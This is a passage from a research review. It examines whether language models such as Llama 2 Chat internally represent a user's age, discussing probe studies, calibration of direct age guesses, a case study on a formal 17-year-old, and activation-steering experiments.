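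A harder dataset would leave more headroom, but the probe's raw score would probably fall, and readers could easily mistake this for a failure of the model. Garg gives an example from small transformers trained on a statistical task, where every reference point is known. When the data changed, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share recovered was

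$$\frac{0.64-0.01}{0.82-0.01} \approx 0.78 \quad \text{before, and} \quad \frac{0.40-0.09}{0.47-0.09} \approx 0.82 \quad \text{after}$$

The model's vectors held about as much information about speaker age as the new data allowed. Real chats probably reveal less about age than conversations written to reveal it, so a lower probe score on real chats would also need to be judged against how much those chats reveal.

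A linear probe can predict the age band of these generated conversations far better than guessing, but no better than word counts can. That accuracy is enough for a monitoring tool, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 Chat has combined the clues into an estimate of age.

### A similar figure for other attributes

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports an AUC above 0.98 for probes of the user's gender, race and social class in three open models with 14 to 24 billion parameters. The study did not probe for age, so this figure is not evidence about age, though it is similar to TalkTuner's.

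Their design would be worth copying for age, because it separates what the probe learned from its training texts and what the model associates with the user:

1. They trained linear probes on 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users state their attributes outright.
2. Each dialogue also mentions another person with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probe has to connect each attribute to the right person.
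3. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to messages that give only an indirect cue, such as a name or a job.

In Magistral 24B, a French model, the gender probe distinguished typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. In the three larger models, the probe's readings for 50 occupations had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women. The class probe's readings correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

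A probe trained on statements like "I'm a woman" should respond to "nurse" only if the model's vectors already connect the two. TalkTuner's probes can't provide this kind of evidence because their training data paired indirect cues for age with the labels. Researchers could look for it by training a probe on users who state their age, then testing it on first names that were popular in different decades.

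Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also studied behaviour, and report that GPT-5 recommended stereotypically male occupations 82.7% of the time when its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with men, and 62.5% of the time when the sport was associated with women. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it refused more than 98% of the time. GPT-5's weights are private, so nobody outside OpenAI could probe it or change its hidden states. The result shows that indirect cues affect its advice, but not whether a direction like the one in the open models is responsible.

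In steering experiments on the open models, adding the race direction shifted the answer to whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. This question asks almost directly about race, so the result is weaker evidence about how the direction affects ordinary advice.

### Whose idea of a teenager?

When GPT-3.5 writes as a 15-year-old, it produces its own version of how a 15-year-old sounds. A probe trained on this text learns to detect apparent age, which is how old a writer seems based on GPT-3.5's version of each age. Apparent age may differ from the writer's real age, and more data from the same source can't correct the difference.

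Suppose half of real teenagers and one in five real adults write casually to a chatbot, but the generator makes every teenager casual and every adult formal. A probe that detects only casual writing will get 100% on the generated conversations. With equal numbers of real teenagers and adults, it will correctly classify 50% of the teenagers and 80% of the adults, or 65% overall. The generated test set contains no formal teenagers or casual adults, so making it larger won't reveal the problem.

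Chen and colleagues tested their probes on real people, but neither test provides much evidence about age. The first used comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without retraining, the gender probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% on these comments, compared with an accuracy of 94% on generated conversations. Probes trained on generated text can therefore largely carry over to real writers, at least for gender.

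In the second test, 19 volunteers chatted with TalkTuner. After six turns, the panel was right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. No children or adolescents took part, and at least 17 of the volunteers were between 18 and 34, which is within the "adult" band. A panel that always displayed "adult" would therefore have been right about the age of at least 89% of them.

### Which details move the probe?

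*What gives you away*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, examines which features of a message change what such probes predict. It covers age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood in Llama 3.2 3B. The author wrote 48 neutral messages and edited one feature at a time to make 520 pairs of messages. The edits include adding an emoji or slang, changing the spelling or grammar, and adding a personal disclosure by the user. For each pair, the author measured how much the probe's score changed and compared this with the effect of random edits.

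The clearest result for age is that expanding contractions ("I'm" to "I am") and switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on any of the five probes. The post's text describes larger effects only for other attributes. For example, an emoji moved the gender score by 0.62 on average, while random edits moved it by 0.035. More complex grammar raised the education estimate, and typos or missing punctuation mostly lowered it.

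The author retrained the probes on three other models and found a very similar pattern, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The author takes this as evidence that different model families make the same assumptions about people. But the probes follow those of Chen and colleagues, and if they were all trained on the same generated conversations, they would also share any stereotypes in those conversations. If GPT-3.5 used more emoji when writing as female users, a probe on any model could learn to associate emoji with "female". The same could happen with slang and age. Training each model's probe on a different source of text would help distinguish these explanations.

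The probe in the post was also skewed toward male. It rated a neutral message as 94% male and "As a mum of three" as about 50% male. "Mum" lowered its raw score by 2.75 and "dad" raised it by 2.75, so the probe responded equally to both words despite the skew. An age probe might similarly place nearly every short message in one band while still responding sensibly to clues. The difference between a probe's readings for two versions of a message is therefore safer to interpret than the band it assigns to either one.

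### Asking the model directly

If a model has an estimate of the user's age, one might expect it to give that estimate when asked. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of asking Llama 2 Chat with their probes, on the same 800 conversations:

| Method | Accuracy for age |
|---|---|
| Question from the user | 48% |
| Question in a system message | 49% |
| Making the chatbot begin its answer with "I think the age of this user is" | 60% |
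| Linear probe | 98% |

Some of the chatbot's wrong answers gave no age. Even when Chen and colleagues wrote the beginning of the answer, the chatbot sometimes continued with "not specified" or a blank. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the chatbot had to guess what the models that generated the data meant by "adolescent". The gap in accuracy between the probe and the chatbot therefore does not prove that the chatbot has an accurate estimate of age that it withholds.

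Direct questions are still useful because researchers have tested them on real people's writing. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), another forum post, gave GPT-3.5 essays of about 300 words from dating profiles written in 2012 and asked whether each author was over 30. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 53.2% for always choosing the more common age group. Most of the post's experiments used 300 profiles, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 12.8-point difference.

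By another measure, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the baseline. The Brier score compares the probabilities that a model gives with what turned out to be true:

$$B = (p_1 - y_1)^2 + (p_2 - y_2)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities for the two bands, and $y$ is 1 for the correct band and 0 for the other. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 of a baseline that assigns every author probabilities equal to the bands' overall shares, 53.2% and 46.8%.

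Both results can be true because the Brier score punishes overconfidence and accuracy ignores it. Imagine a model that always gives 86% to the band it prefers. It scores $2 \times 0.14^2 \approx 0.04$ when it is right and $2 \times 0.86^2 \approx 1.48$ when it is wrong. If it is right 66% of the time, its average is

$$0.66 \times 0.04 + 0.34 \times 1.48 \approx 0.53$$

If the same model gave 66% to its preferred band each time, its guesses would be just as accurate, but its Brier score would be 0.45, which beats the baseline. The post concludes from the Brier scores that GPT-3.5 guesses age no better than the baseline, but it would be more accurate to say that it guesses better and its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

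The authors also tried correcting the probabilities afterwards with isotonic regression, which keeps the order of the essays from least to most likely "older" but adjusts the numbers to match how often each prediction is correct. Accuracy hardly changed, at 67%, while the Brier score improved to 0.31. (This is slightly too good. A well-calibrated model with 67% accuracy would score about 0.33 at best, by being certain about a third of the essays and undecided about the rest. Sampling error may explain the difference.)

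An accuracy of 66% with two age bands is much lower than 98% with four, which suggests that real age is much harder to infer than the age in a generator's instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real ages, though, because the model, the texts and the method also differ. The boundary at 30 also makes the two-band task harder, since many people of 29 and 32 write alike.

### Newer models and a formal 17-year-old

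Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six newer models on a case where real and apparent age differ. Three students had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old boy wrote the most formal and hedged answer, while the 45-year-old man wrote the most casual one, about season tickets for ice hockey. The third writer was a 28-year-old woman. In the main test, the models had to match the three answers to the three writers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In another test, they had to estimate each writer's age without being given options. Lee scored an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17.

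| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Correct open estimates for the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Claude was the most accurate model, but the three least accurate models were on average more confident. DeepSeek attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults 90% of the time. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that people adapt their writing to their audience, raised one model's accuracy by 21 points. Without that sentence, the model may have been treating formal writing as a sign of adulthood.

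These percentages measure how consistently a model answers one puzzle, not how often it is right about people in general, because all of the hundreds of sessions used the same three texts. Lee chose the texts because they run against the stereotype and presents the work as a case study. The options also included each writer's gender, so a model that recognised the woman's answer had only two left to assign. This may partly explain why matching was so much easier than estimating an age.

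The evidence from linear probes about speakers' real age is very limited, since it comes from the 19 adults who tried TalkTuner. The evidence from direct questions is modest. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline on dating profiles, but Lee's example shows that several newer models can be confidently wrong when a writer doesn't sound their age. The obvious next step is to run TalkTuner's probe on texts by many people of known age from all four age bands, and compare it with a word-count baseline trained on the same generated conversations.

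### Does the best reader steer best?

Chen and colleagues tested whether their age probes affect the chatbot's answers, using two sets of probes. They trained the "reading" probes, which reached 98% accuracy, at the end of the added sentence about the user's age. They trained the "control" probes at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot answers an ordinary request.

They wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on age, such as "Can you suggest some fun outdoor activities for me?" For each question, they steered the chatbot once towards "older adult" and once towards "adolescent" by adding a multiple of the probe's weights at layers 20 to 29 throughout the answer. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the two age groups. Random guessing would be right for half of the questions on average.

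| Probe | Best accuracy, age | Steering success, age | Steering success, all four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 98% | 27 of 30 | 105 of 120 |
| Control | 96% | 30 of 30 | 117 of 120 |

The control probe steered better for age than the probe that predicted age best. The difference of three questions could easily be chance, but the control probes also steered better for gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the gap over all 120 questions is too large to attribute to chance.

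Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes work better because they learned from many different user requests. They also plot the hidden states and find that steering with the reading probe, but not the control probe, pushes them outside their normal range. The control probes may also work better for the simpler reason that the researchers added the direction at the position where the chatbot was about to respond, which is the kind of position those probes had learned from. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and strength using the control probes, then applied the same settings to the reading probes.

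Steering changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The outdoor activities suggested for adolescents included rock climbing and kayaking, while those for older adults included a leisurely walk, bird watching and croquet. A different speaker age should produce this kind of change, and a general disturbance to the model seems unlikely to have caused it.

The direction may not stand for age alone. The answers for adolescents open with "Hey there!" and contain emoji, while one answer for older adults opens with "Good day!" GPT-4 could have identified many answers from their style, so the perfect score doesn't show that the advice itself changed on all 30 questions. Rewriting every answer in the same style and counting how often the recommendations still change would settle this.

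These results are good evidence that Llama 2 Chat's advice changes when researchers add an age direction, but weaker evidence that this direction affects its advice in ordinary conversations. Testing that would require removing age information from conversations with clear signs of age, refitting the probe to confirm that the information is gone, and checking whether the advice becomes less specific to the user's age group.

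The chatbot's behaviour may well depend on the user's apparent age rather than their actual age. One man in the TalkTuner study noticed that the panel classified him as female and that the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the probe was wrong about the person but matched how the chatbot treated them. If the same holds for age, a probe that classifies Lee's 17-year-old as an adult would still correctly predict that he will get advice suited to an adult. Researchers could check this with real users of known age by taking the conversations where the probe's age band differs from the user's and judging which band the advice fits.
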